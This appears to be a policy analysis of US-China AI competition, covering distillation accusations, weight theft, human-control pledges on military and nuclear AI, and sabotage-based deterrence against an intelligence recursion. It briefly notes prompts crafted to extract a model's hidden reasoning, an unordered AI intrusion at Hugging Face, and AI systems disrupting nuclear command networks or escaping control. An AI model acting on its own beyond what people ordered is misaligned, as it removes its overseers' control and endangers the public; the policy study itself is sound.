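A company can use distillation to acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. A developer might send a leading model a million programming problems, keep the answers that work and train its own model to produce similar ones. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Reuters also notes that distillation is not illegal, that developers elsewhere use it, and that it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

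American companies began to complain loudly about distillation in early 2026. Anthropic said that three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges that it judged to be distillation attempts, as Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. In July OpenAI detected a campaign that it linked in part to people associated with Moonshot. On July 24 and 25 it saw more than 4,000 users send up to 16,000 requests using one suspicious technique, or roughly four requests each. In both cases individual users looked ordinary, so the companies had to infer a common purpose from the pattern across users.

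The US government took up the complaint in a White House memorandum in April and in much more detail on September 8, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. They said the companies had evaded geographic restrictions through a gray market of intermediaries, known as transfer stations, and that distillation was the core of their AI development.

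The advisory has some weaknesses as a public accusation. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The dates as printed cannot be right, because the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used those two for later versions, or the agencies may have merged two lists. The agencies also say that Moonshot distilled GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gave away for anyone to download and build on. Neither detail disproves the main charge, but both give a skeptical reader in Beijing a reason to question the advisory.

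The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness," which is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered or supported the campaigns. Awareness alone would not violate even the 2015 terms.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it called distillation a neutral technique that American firms also use, including on Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports that the ministry also objected to the contracts the Chinese companies were accused of breaking, saying that American developers had abused their market power to impose unfair terms, including overly broad geographic restrictions.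 Moonshot has separately attributed the improvements in its Kimi K3 model to design changes and denied that they came from distillation.

The two governments are closer on the principle than this exchange suggests. When American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the Chinese said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to a US official, though they made no firm commitment. That same month Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft." Both sides therefore accept theft as a limit, but they disagree about which conduct counts as theft, so the limit cannot help them as a focal point.

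Officials could draw the line at breaking into a computer. This rule is the most like "no gas," because it depends only on whether the taker got past a barrier or used a service that the developer had opened. It would also permit nearly everything in the American advisory. OpenAI confirmed that Moonshot had not hacked its systems, broken encryption or entered a database, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* The users had worded their prompts so that the model would output reasoning that is normally hidden. Lawyers could disagree about whether that counts as getting past a barrier or as ordinary use of the service.

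A rule against breaching a developer's terms of use would cover far more, but it would let American companies set the limit that China had to observe and change it whenever they liked. A rule against distillation on an "industrial scale" would have the same problem as any limit on a level. Nobody could explain why 16 million exchanges were too many and 10 million were not, and a company could spread its requests over more accounts until each looked harmless. False names and hidden locations are a more promising sign, since a firm that disguises itself presumably knows it is unwelcome. However, many people in China use intermediaries just to reach a service closed to them, so disguise does not prove intent to copy.

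Some American policy experts prefer not to separate these acts. Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony to a House committee, treated distillation alongside economic theft and espionage as ways to "steal and subvert" American AI. Grouping them makes sense for a company deciding what to defend against, but it is probably a mistake for a tacit limit. Copying weights is a clear act, and it becomes harder to single out when it is tied to the less clear one of asking a model too many questions. If Washington already calls distillation theft and threatens sanctions over it, Beijing has less reason to think it will gain anything by leaving the weights alone.

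The timing of the accusations has not helped either. The September accusation came shortly before Xi's visit to the United States, and a similar one in April preceded Trump's visit to Beijing (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*). Chinese officials could easily take both as bargaining moves. Fudan University's commentary describes the April memorandum as an effort to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests.

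For now the American response relies more on defense than on restraint. The three agencies advise developers to watch for unusual accounts, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. A developer can do this without proving anything to a foreign government, although it will sometimes give an innocent customer worse answers. Once someone has taken the weights, the developer can no longer alter the answers that person gets from the model.

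### Whether theft steadies the rivalry

Theft is a danger, but it may also relieve some of the pressure on states to attack a rival's AI project. Katzke and Futerman consider a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at almost every mental task. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and could even defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. A rival that expected this would regard the project as a threat to its survival. It might attack the leader's data centers, or it might keep pace by stealing the leader's research and weights.

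This leaves the leader with a dilemma. Its expensive lead will not last if spying works, but security good enough to stop spying may provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman use the dilemma to argue against racing and for a verified agreement. They do not recommend theft, but their reasoning implies that a follower able to steal has less need to bomb, so an effective limit on theft could make an attack on data centers more likely.

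Spying can also reassure a government, which may learn from a rival's internal reports that the breakthrough it fears is years away. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction also begins with espionage, but there a state uses the information to choose what to sabotage. The victim of an intrusion cannot easily know whether the intruder came to look, to copy or to prepare an attack, and it may well assume the worst.

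Soviet espionage in the Manhattan Project is the obvious historical comparison. It probably saved Soviet scientists a year or two, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. The end of the American monopoly made an American attack less attractive, but it may also have emboldened Stalin. He approved the North Korean invasion of the South a few months after the test, and some historians count the bomb among his reasons.

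Katzke and Futerman describe a similar trade-off for AI. They think the state that is behind might not attack if it believed it could still win, but this would require a dangerously close race in which both sides put nearly everything into going faster. A leader with a comfortable margin has time to stop and test its models, but it may decide otherwise if it expects thieves to erase that margin. Theft could therefore reduce the risk of war between the two states while raising the risk that one of them loses control of the AI it builds.

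The stabilizing effect also depends on what the follower can do with the stolen weights. They bring the follower level with the leader on the day of the theft, but the leader keeps its chips and researchers and starts to pull ahead again. Distillation probably narrows the gap less, since the student model learns only from the teacher model's outputs. Bessent boasted in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

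On balance, the argument explains the follower's motives more convincingly than it justifies tolerating theft. A government that fears falling permanently behind will see stealing a model as cheaper than building one and much safer than bombing a rival's. It would give up that option only if it expected serious punishment or some other way to keep up. The threat of sanctions may have been punishment enough in 2015, but the thefts then offered a better turbine or a new drug, and no Chinese leader thought the survival of the state depended on those.

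Chip controls are making it harder for Chinese companies to keep up without stealing weights. On November 19, 2026, a new American rule extended the controls to some overseas data centers that Chinese companies use remotely. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the controls to hurt the long training runs behind flagship models, while measures against distillation mainly slow the smaller updates in between. Stolen weights would let a company skip such a training run, so the controls make theft more valuable. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning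 whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, Beijing will lose less by not stealing American weights.

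## AI in nuclear command and military decisions

The United States and China have jointly stated a limit on only one of the three acts. In November 2024 their presidents agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had also agreed to keep people involved in all major military operations. Only Bessent has described this second agreement, and his account differs from what China published.

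### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorized talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in late 2023. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel. But when their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the talks soon turned to American export controls.

The presidents made more progress that November in Peru. The Los Angeles Times says they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That would be a very broad limit, because command and control includes the satellites, radars and communications a president relies on to know what is happening. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes the pledge more accurately, as a principle that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Under that principle,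 AI could still sort the satellite data used to make such a decision.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the accord "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks. He found the new administration uninterested until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, a senior American official said the White House wanted to start talks about an AI channel but had not settled what form it would take. At that summit, the two leaders decided to build what Xi later called a relationship of "constructive strategic stability," but they did not agree on the channel until September.

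Xi came to the White House on September 24. According to Xinhua, he said in the talks that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI, and should guard together against its misuse and keep it under human control. The White House then issued a fact sheet, summarized in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (the Trump administration's name for AI) and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but did not make clear which incidents would count or what each government would tell the other.

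The September summit produced no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later.

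### What each side says about Shenzhen

Bessent said in a CNBC interview on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions." The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

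Bessent's three sentences describe different rules. The first covers every military decision an AI system makes, including a drone's choice of target. The second covers only major actions. The third covers only the launch of a major operation, so a government could follow it and still let AI run the rest of the operation after a person started it.

Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention any military rule. In it, Xi says that the two countries should improve communication and coordination, guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This sentence comes at the end of a passage about Taiwan, trade, drugs and telephone fraud. The Chinese foreign ministry's account is equally general, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. VOA did not find the military agreement in any written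 statement released after the talks.

Trump's own description was looser still. According to *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026), he told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to set some limits, at least a minimum. When the interviewer asked what the minimum was, he replied that they had not discussed definitions.

| Date | Speaker | What people should control |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi together | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
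| September 24, 2026 | Xi | AI technology |
| November 10, 2026 | Bessent | "This technology" |
| November 19, 2026 | Xi | AI, always |
| November 20, 2026 | Bessent | Any military decision AI makes; major military actions; the launch of a major military operation |

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on November 19, and the three presidents issued a written declaration. The full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks. It does not mention AI, though it would have been a natural place to repeat the 2024 pledge and bring Russia into it.

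Who attended the talks may also matter. United Daily News' *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通* (2026) lists the officials who joined Trump and Xi for their two-way talks. It names the American secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury and the Chinese ministers of foreign affairs and finance, but no defense minister or serving officer from either country. Xi commands China's armed forces, so he could certainly have given such a promise. But military staffs would have to carry it out, and they seem to have had little part in making it.

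Bessent may still have reported the conversation accurately. A general promise to keep AI under human control would include military AI, and Beijing had a reason not to publish details that might bind its forces. But a limit that depends on expectations works only if both sides expect the same thing. A Chinese officer who knew only the Xinhua text would not know that the limit applied only to "major" operations.

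Little seems to have come of the understanding. On November 28, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. In Shenzhen, the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability, which could eventually include a written version of the understanding. Their next meeting was expected in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

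### Why the two governments could agree

The 2024 pledge that a person must decide on any nuclear launch is easy to state and remember, and people can understand it without measuring what an AI system can do. Like "no gas," the rule sets the limit at zero, and every government already recognizes nuclear weapons as different in kind from other weapons.

The human-control pledge also doesn't restrict the technological race. When CNBC asked how the United States could cooperate on military limits while trying to win that race, Bessent answered that these were "two very different" matters. He said of the race, "We must stay ahead," and that the pledge had "nothing to do with competition" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). A company can train a far more capable model next year without affecting who may order a nuclear strike, so Bessent could support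 both the pledge and tighter chip controls in the same interview.

Trump also raised nuclear arms control on the same trip but made no progress. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals, arguing that its own is much smaller. Trump told a reporter on his flight home that it was very hard for anyone with 4,000 nuclear weapons to say they would give up half. Here a limit on a level failed, with China citing the unequal arsenals, while a limit on an act succeeded. The two cases are not fully comparable, because cutting an arsenal means destroying weapons, usually under inspection, while the AI pledge required only a statement.

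Both governments also had their own reasons to keep people in charge. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 had already committed the United States to keeping a person involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In China, the Communist Party insists on controlling the armed forces, and a machine that could start a war by itself would threaten that control. If each government would have kept the rule anyway, the agreement changed very little.

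Whether the rule would survive on self-interest alone depends on how much speed is worth. Suppose that handing a decision to AI costs a government 3 in added risk of a catastrophic mistake. Acting faster is worth *a* if the rival still relies on people and *b* if the rival has also handed the decision over. If the government thinks there is a probability *q* that the rival has done so, delegating pays when

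*a*(1 − *q*) + *bq* > 3.

The numbers in this table are invented, but they cover the main possibilities.

| Situation | *a* | *b* | When delegating pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike | 1 | 2 | Never |
| Nuclear forces that look vulnerable | 1 | 4 | If *q* is above 67% |
| The same forces in a crisis | 1 | 10 | If *q* is above 22% |
| Fast combat between drones | 4 | 10 | Always |

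In the first row, both governments keep people in charge without any agreement. The second and third rows resemble the stag hunt, in which each side would show restraint if it expected the other to. A pledge can help there by lowering *q*, but in a crisis even a modest suspicion is enough to undo it. In the last row, as in the prisoners' dilemma, each side delegates regardless of what it expects the other to do.

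The 2024 pledge probably belongs in the first two rows. China's smaller arsenal gives it more reason to fear a first strike, so the second row may describe China better than the United States. Bessent's version also covers conventional war, where speed is worth much more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A military with that aim has a reason to shorten the time a person takes to decide, even if it never removes the person from the decision.

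### Nobody can see who decided

The earlier argument for limits on acts depends on a rival being able to tell when someone has broken one. In nuclear command, a rival probably could not, because a missile launched by an AI system looks exactly like one launched on a president's order.

Inspection would be hard to arrange even between friendlier states. The procedures for ordering a nuclear launch are among a government's most closely guarded secrets, because an enemy who understood them might be able to block the order. AI's role also depends on unwritten habits and on software that operators can update overnight. An inspector might confirm that a control room had a seat and controls for a person without learning whether that person ever rejected the AI's advice.

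Neither government can see whether the other is keeping the pledge made in Peru, which makes the pledge easier to give and to break. They also cannot build confidence by watching each other comply, as both sides could in the Korean War each time American aircraft turned back at the Yalu. Two years without a known incident since the pledge are as consistent with secret delegation to AI that has not yet gone wrong as with careful compliance.

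The incident channel could help a little by letting one government explain to the other that nobody had ordered an AI system's intrusion, as nobody ordered the July break-in at Hugging Face. In September, a group of American and Chinese security experts, whose dialogue informs official discussions, asked both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network or starts a military cyber operation. Leaders might then have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

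The human-control pledge would not prevent such a crisis. In the experts' example, people still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so neither government breaks the pledge. But the AI system disturbs the network, and people have to decide under pressure what the disturbance means, which could lead the two governments into war by mistake.

### Degrees of human involvement

Bessent's phrase "without a human being involved" does not distinguish between degrees of involvement. A human is involved whether a commander studies the evidence independently and uses AI only to check the conclusion, chooses among three plans that an AI system drafted, or approves the system's single recommendation within a few seconds.

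Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني* (2026) reports that arms-control experts distinguish between taking part in a decision and controlling it. An AI system might gather the information, pick the target and set the time of the attack before asking an officer to approve. The approval becomes a formality if the officer has too little time to check the advice or no independent information to check it against. People also tend to trust automated recommendations even when these are wrong, which is known as automation bias. To have real control, an officer would need to understand why the system chose a target, weigh the risks and be able to refuse or cancel the attack.

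Suppose an AI system recommends 200 targets, 4 of them wrong, and an officer has ten minutes to approve the list, or three seconds per target. If the officer catches only one error in twenty at that speed, nearly all 4 errors get through. If the officer has enough time to catch three errors in four, only 1 gets through. A person approves every strike in both cases, so both would satisfy a rule that requires only human involvement.

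Bessent's account also doesn't specify what a person has to approve. Centrum.cz asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each attack. The word "major" is also unclear, since no public statement specifies whether it covers a raid by fifty drones or a cyberattack on one power station. Schelling asked why anyone would stop at ten atomic bombs and not eleven, and the same question applies to a limit on the number of drones.

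The 2024 pledge is clearer because it applies to a kind of weapon. Bessent's version extends the rule to major operations, so it covers far more of what might go wrong, but whether an operation is major is a matter of degree. Schelling's theory therefore suggests that the newer limit will be the weaker one.

Even the nuclear rule lets AI handle warning, planning and the choice of targets, so a person may have little left to decide. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have been much larger and partly because ground radar had not confirmed it. He could doubt the warning because he had other evidence.

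An AI system that combined satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one assessment might be more accurate than the Soviet warning system. It might also leave an officer in Petrov's position with no separate source to check the assessment against. The president would still make the decision, as the 2024 pledge requires, but a mistake in the assessment could determine it.

Liao agrees with Trump and Xi on the principle, but he thinks that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders may come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime. He told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. Officials could work on those scenarios together without revealing how their own command systems operate. They might agree, for instance, that no early-warning report should reach a president solely through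 an AI assessment. This rule would be almost as simple as the 2024 pledge and cover more of the danger, but neither side could verify it.

### The Pentagon's new command

On September 30, seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a four-star officer would lead a new Autonomous Warfare Command, intended to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), the Pentagon will test these systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. A year-long preparatory effort, Project Agincourt, will bring soldiers, engineers and private companies together to develop weapons faster.

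The Pentagon plans to establish the Autonomous Warfare Command in late 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each military service will also create its own component. These plans for a large, permanent organization are better evidence of American intentions than a sentence in a television interview.

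The command does not contradict Bessent's narrowest version of the pledge, because a person could order an attack and then leave a thousand drones to find their own targets. Much of Hegseth's speech was about buying equipment. When he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he meant the military's slow purchasing system. His announcement does not propose handing nuclear decisions to AI, and cheap drones have little to do with nuclear command.

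Bessent's broadest version of the pledge, which would require people to be involved in any military decision AI makes, would seem to rule out a drone that selects and attacks a target after losing its radio link. Drones have often decided battles in Ukraine, and the Pentagon is unlikely to give up that kind of autonomy because of an unwritten understanding. A Chinese planner who compared the pledge with the new command would sensibly conclude that Washington meant the narrow version or had not decided what it meant.

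American law could reduce the uncertainty. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability, judgment and skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress had not passed either by late November. A statute would remain in force after a change of treasury secretary. Chinese officials could read its definitions, and an American officer who ignored it would risk punishment at home, though it would not let China inspect American command posts.

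### What the pledges are worth as evidence

The human-control pledges fit the claim that rivals can limit acts more easily than capability levels. But they are poor evidence that rivals can set such limits tacitly, by watching each other's conduct, because Biden and Xi stated this one after their officials had negotiated over it.

The evidence is weaker still because both governments wanted people in charge anyway, and neither has yet wanted to break its pledge. All the figures here are guesses. The chance of seeing such a pledge by now might be 90 percent if the theory is right and 70 percent if it is wrong. Someone who gave the theory a 50 percent chance beforehand should then raise that only to about 56 percent. A war in which both sides waited for human decisions even when waiting hurt them would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of that were 60 percent under the theory and 20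 percent otherwise, the same person should move from 50 to 75 percent.

The pledge's survival is somewhat better evidence. Trump's administration returned to the principle of human control despite its early lack of interest in Biden's talks, and the September experts built their proposal on the 2024 principle. This pattern fits Schelling's thinking. Once leaders have named a limit, their successors have an obvious place to start, even if they would rather not credit those leaders.

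Both administrations may have found the same idea attractive for the same reasons, without the first pledge influencing the second. That reading has some support, since Bessent did not repeat the nuclear formula and neither leader's published account of Shenzhen mentions Peru. If both governments plainly restated the 2024 pledge in identical words, that would be stronger evidence that it has become a precedent.

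## The case for a capability limit: a decisive lead and threatened sabotage

The United States and China could keep every limit considered so far and still race to build the most capable AI. Even if neither bombed a data center, copied the other's weights or let software order a nuclear launch, one might become strong enough to dictate terms to the other. A government that expected to lose would have little reason to keep its limits. The main argument for limiting capability as well is that limits on acts do not remove this danger.

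### What a decisive lead would mean

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Patell and Guest also require that the state be able to hold that position indefinitely. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two degrees of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most contests, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome that deterrent too, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by building a missile defense that stopped any retaliation.

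The most likely route to such a lead is an intelligence recursion, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's term for AI research that runs without people. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. At that rate, a rival that needed three months to notice the recursion, confirm it and decide what to do would face two and a half years' worth of progress.

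It is far from clear that any lead in AI could defeat a nuclear arsenal. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon argued that states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. His argument appeared in Perry World House's collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), points out that a government can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. He thinks an attempt to disable a whole arsenal could leave dozens of warheads working.

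Delaney also distinguishes being able to win from being able to win without heavy losses. Even with a decisive advantage, the United States might lose some cities or give up valuable trade if it tried to subjugate China, so it might leave China alone. But Chinese leaders would have to decide what to do before they knew whether the advantage was real or how the United States would use it.

### The commitment problem

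War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments should usually be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail is the commitment problem, in which a state that is about to become much stronger cannot make a believable promise to respect the bargain afterward. Patell and Guest cite a 2006 article by the political scientist Robert Powell as the standard demonstration that a shift in power can lead to war even when each side fully knows the other's strength and motives.

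In a hypothetical example, two states share benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. If they fight this year, the winner takes everything. Each has an even chance of winning and loses 10 in the fighting, so each expects 40 from a war. An even split would give each 50, so both should prefer peace.

But suppose that after the first year one state's AI will raise its chance of winning a war to 90 percent. The remaining nine years are worth 90. The weaker state could expect to gain only 9 by fighting over them and would lose 10 in the war, so it would do better to surrender everything. The stronger state could take the whole 90 without a fight.

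The weaker state can foresee this. Even if its rival gave it all of the first year's benefits, it would get only 10 from peace, compared with 40 from attacking immediately. So it attacks, although an even split would have left both states better off. The stronger state would promise to continue sharing, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once its AI was ready.

In practice, the weaker state would not be certain of losing everything. Let *q* be the probability that its rival gains such a lead and uses it, *L* the weaker state's loss if that happens, and *c* the cost of attacking now. If the two would otherwise go on sharing evenly, attacking pays when

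*qL* > *c*.

In the example *L* is 45, the weaker state's half of the last nine years. The other values in this table are also invented.

| Situation | *L* | *c* | When attacking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent lead, limited war | 45 | 10 | If *q* is above 22% |
| Lead that lasts three years, limited war | 15 | 10 | If *q* is above 67% |
| Permanent lead, war likely to turn nuclear | 45 | 40 | If *q* is above 89% |
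| Lead that lasts three years, war likely to turn nuclear | 15 | 40 | Never |

A tacit limit on attacks raises *c*, because a state that breaks it exposes its own data centers to retaliation. But it doesn't change *q* or *L*, which may both grow as the race goes on. A capability limit that worked would keep *q* low from the start. Nuclear weapons already make *c* very high, which may do more to prevent an attack on American or Chinese soil than any special limit on data centers.

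A government loses less by sabotage than by war, so sabotage becomes tempting sooner. If quiet sabotage meant a loss of 2 and reduced the expected loss from a permanent lead by a third, it would be worth doing whenever *q* was above 13 percent. A government might therefore keep to the limit on bombing long after it had abandoned one on sabotage.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would use that temptation to enforce a capability limit. Its clearest trigger is a rival's attempt at an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think other states would feel threatened by such an attempt because the rival could dominate them if it kept control of its AI, and the AI might endanger everyone if it didn't.

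Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM with the efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as the situation rivals are already in, because large data centers are hard to defend. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it.

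*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that gives the rival several chances to back down.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Spying | Reading a developer's internal messages; entering its employees' devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights; quietly spoiling a training run; making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Openly disabling a data center or its power plant by cyberattack; deleting code |
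| Armed attack | Striking a data center or its power plant with weapons |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centers; threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

The second step combines sabotage and theft. Spoiling a training run slows the leader, while stealing the weights helps the thief catch up but leaves the leader's project intact. Both reduce the lead, but theft alone would not stop a recursion that might get out of control.

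Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend measures to keep the threats from causing a war. Governments would explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of an invasion. They would improve their cyberweapons so that they rarely needed missiles, and build data centers far from cities. They would agree not to fortify those sites, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defenses against nuclear missiles. Inspections would help each side tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. In time, AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a site had complied, without revealing its secrets.

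Some of these measures require a government to leave itself exposed. Delaney adds that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want developers to reach the highest of RAND's five security levels. With security below that level, rivals could see what developers were doing and interfere by cyberattack, which is less dangerous than bombing. American security agencies would have to tolerate the intrusions they now try to prevent.

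### Acts that enforce a level

Every step on the MAIM ladder is an act, but the trigger is a level of capability. The steps include stealing weights and attacking data centers, so a firm norm against either would remove part of the threat that enforces the capability limit. A government that relied on that threat would have a reason to oppose the norm. Using AI in nuclear command is not on the ladder, and the two governments have managed to state a limit on it, perhaps partly because neither needs to break that limit to restrain the other.

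The two sides could try to combine the two approaches by forbidding attacks on data centers unless a rival was automating its AI research. But this exception would have the same problem as a rule permitting some poison gas. Each side would decide for itself whether the exception applied, using evidence the other couldn't see, and an observer couldn't tell whether an attack enforced the rule or broke it.

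A more promising compromise is to limit how far either side escalates. Both governments would recognize that open sabotage differs in kind from hidden sabotage, and missiles from cyberattacks. They might tolerate spying and covert interference but still treat an armed attack as out of bounds. Such a limit could develop without an agreement, because it extends what governments already do. MAIM would depend on it, since a government could not use one step to warn a rival that worse was coming unless the steps were clearly distinct.

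### Can sabotage stop a project?

MIRI doubts that the threat would deter anyone. Four of its seven conditions for successful deterrence are that the state making the threat can carry it out, that it is willing to, that the damage would outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and that the rival takes that damage into account.

The first of these may already fail, because sabotage often causes only delay. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips may be spread among several operators and differ in design, so a defender could probably shut off the power before an attack reached most of them. In strategy games MIRI describes, players representing the United States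 and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. MIRI admits the sample is small.

RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If so, a government that wanted to do more than cause delays would have to threaten damage beyond the AI project. MIRI considers such a threat, called deterrence by punishment, more likely to cause uncontrolled escalation.

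But delay might be enough for a country that is close behind. If China were seven months behind, a six-month interruption to American development would nearly close the gap, as long as China's own work continued. The same interruption would do little for Russia, which has no comparable program. The country that gains least from sabotage could also be the most dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI program might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

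Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a different objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja report it, a state would lose its program whether it obeyed the threat or defied it and suffered sabotage, so it would have little reason to obey. For example, if a finished project is worth 10 and sabotage would succeed 70 percent of the time, racing on is worth 3 on average, while giving up is worth nothing.

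Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably answer that the threat should be tied to especially dangerous methods, such as handing all the research to AI, so that a state could obey by taking a slower route. If the slower route were worth 6 and attracted no sabotage, a state that faced the threat would choose it. They add that a rival determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But the slower route still produces more capable AI each year. The threat could hold off full automation while human researchers, with increasing help from AI, kept getting closer to it.

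### Can a rival see the trigger?

Even effective sabotage is dangerous if a government cannot tell when to use it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two possible mistakes. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and trigger an unnecessary attack. Or they might miss a new model design that put China far ahead, and respond too late.

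Arnold gives four reasons to expect such errors:

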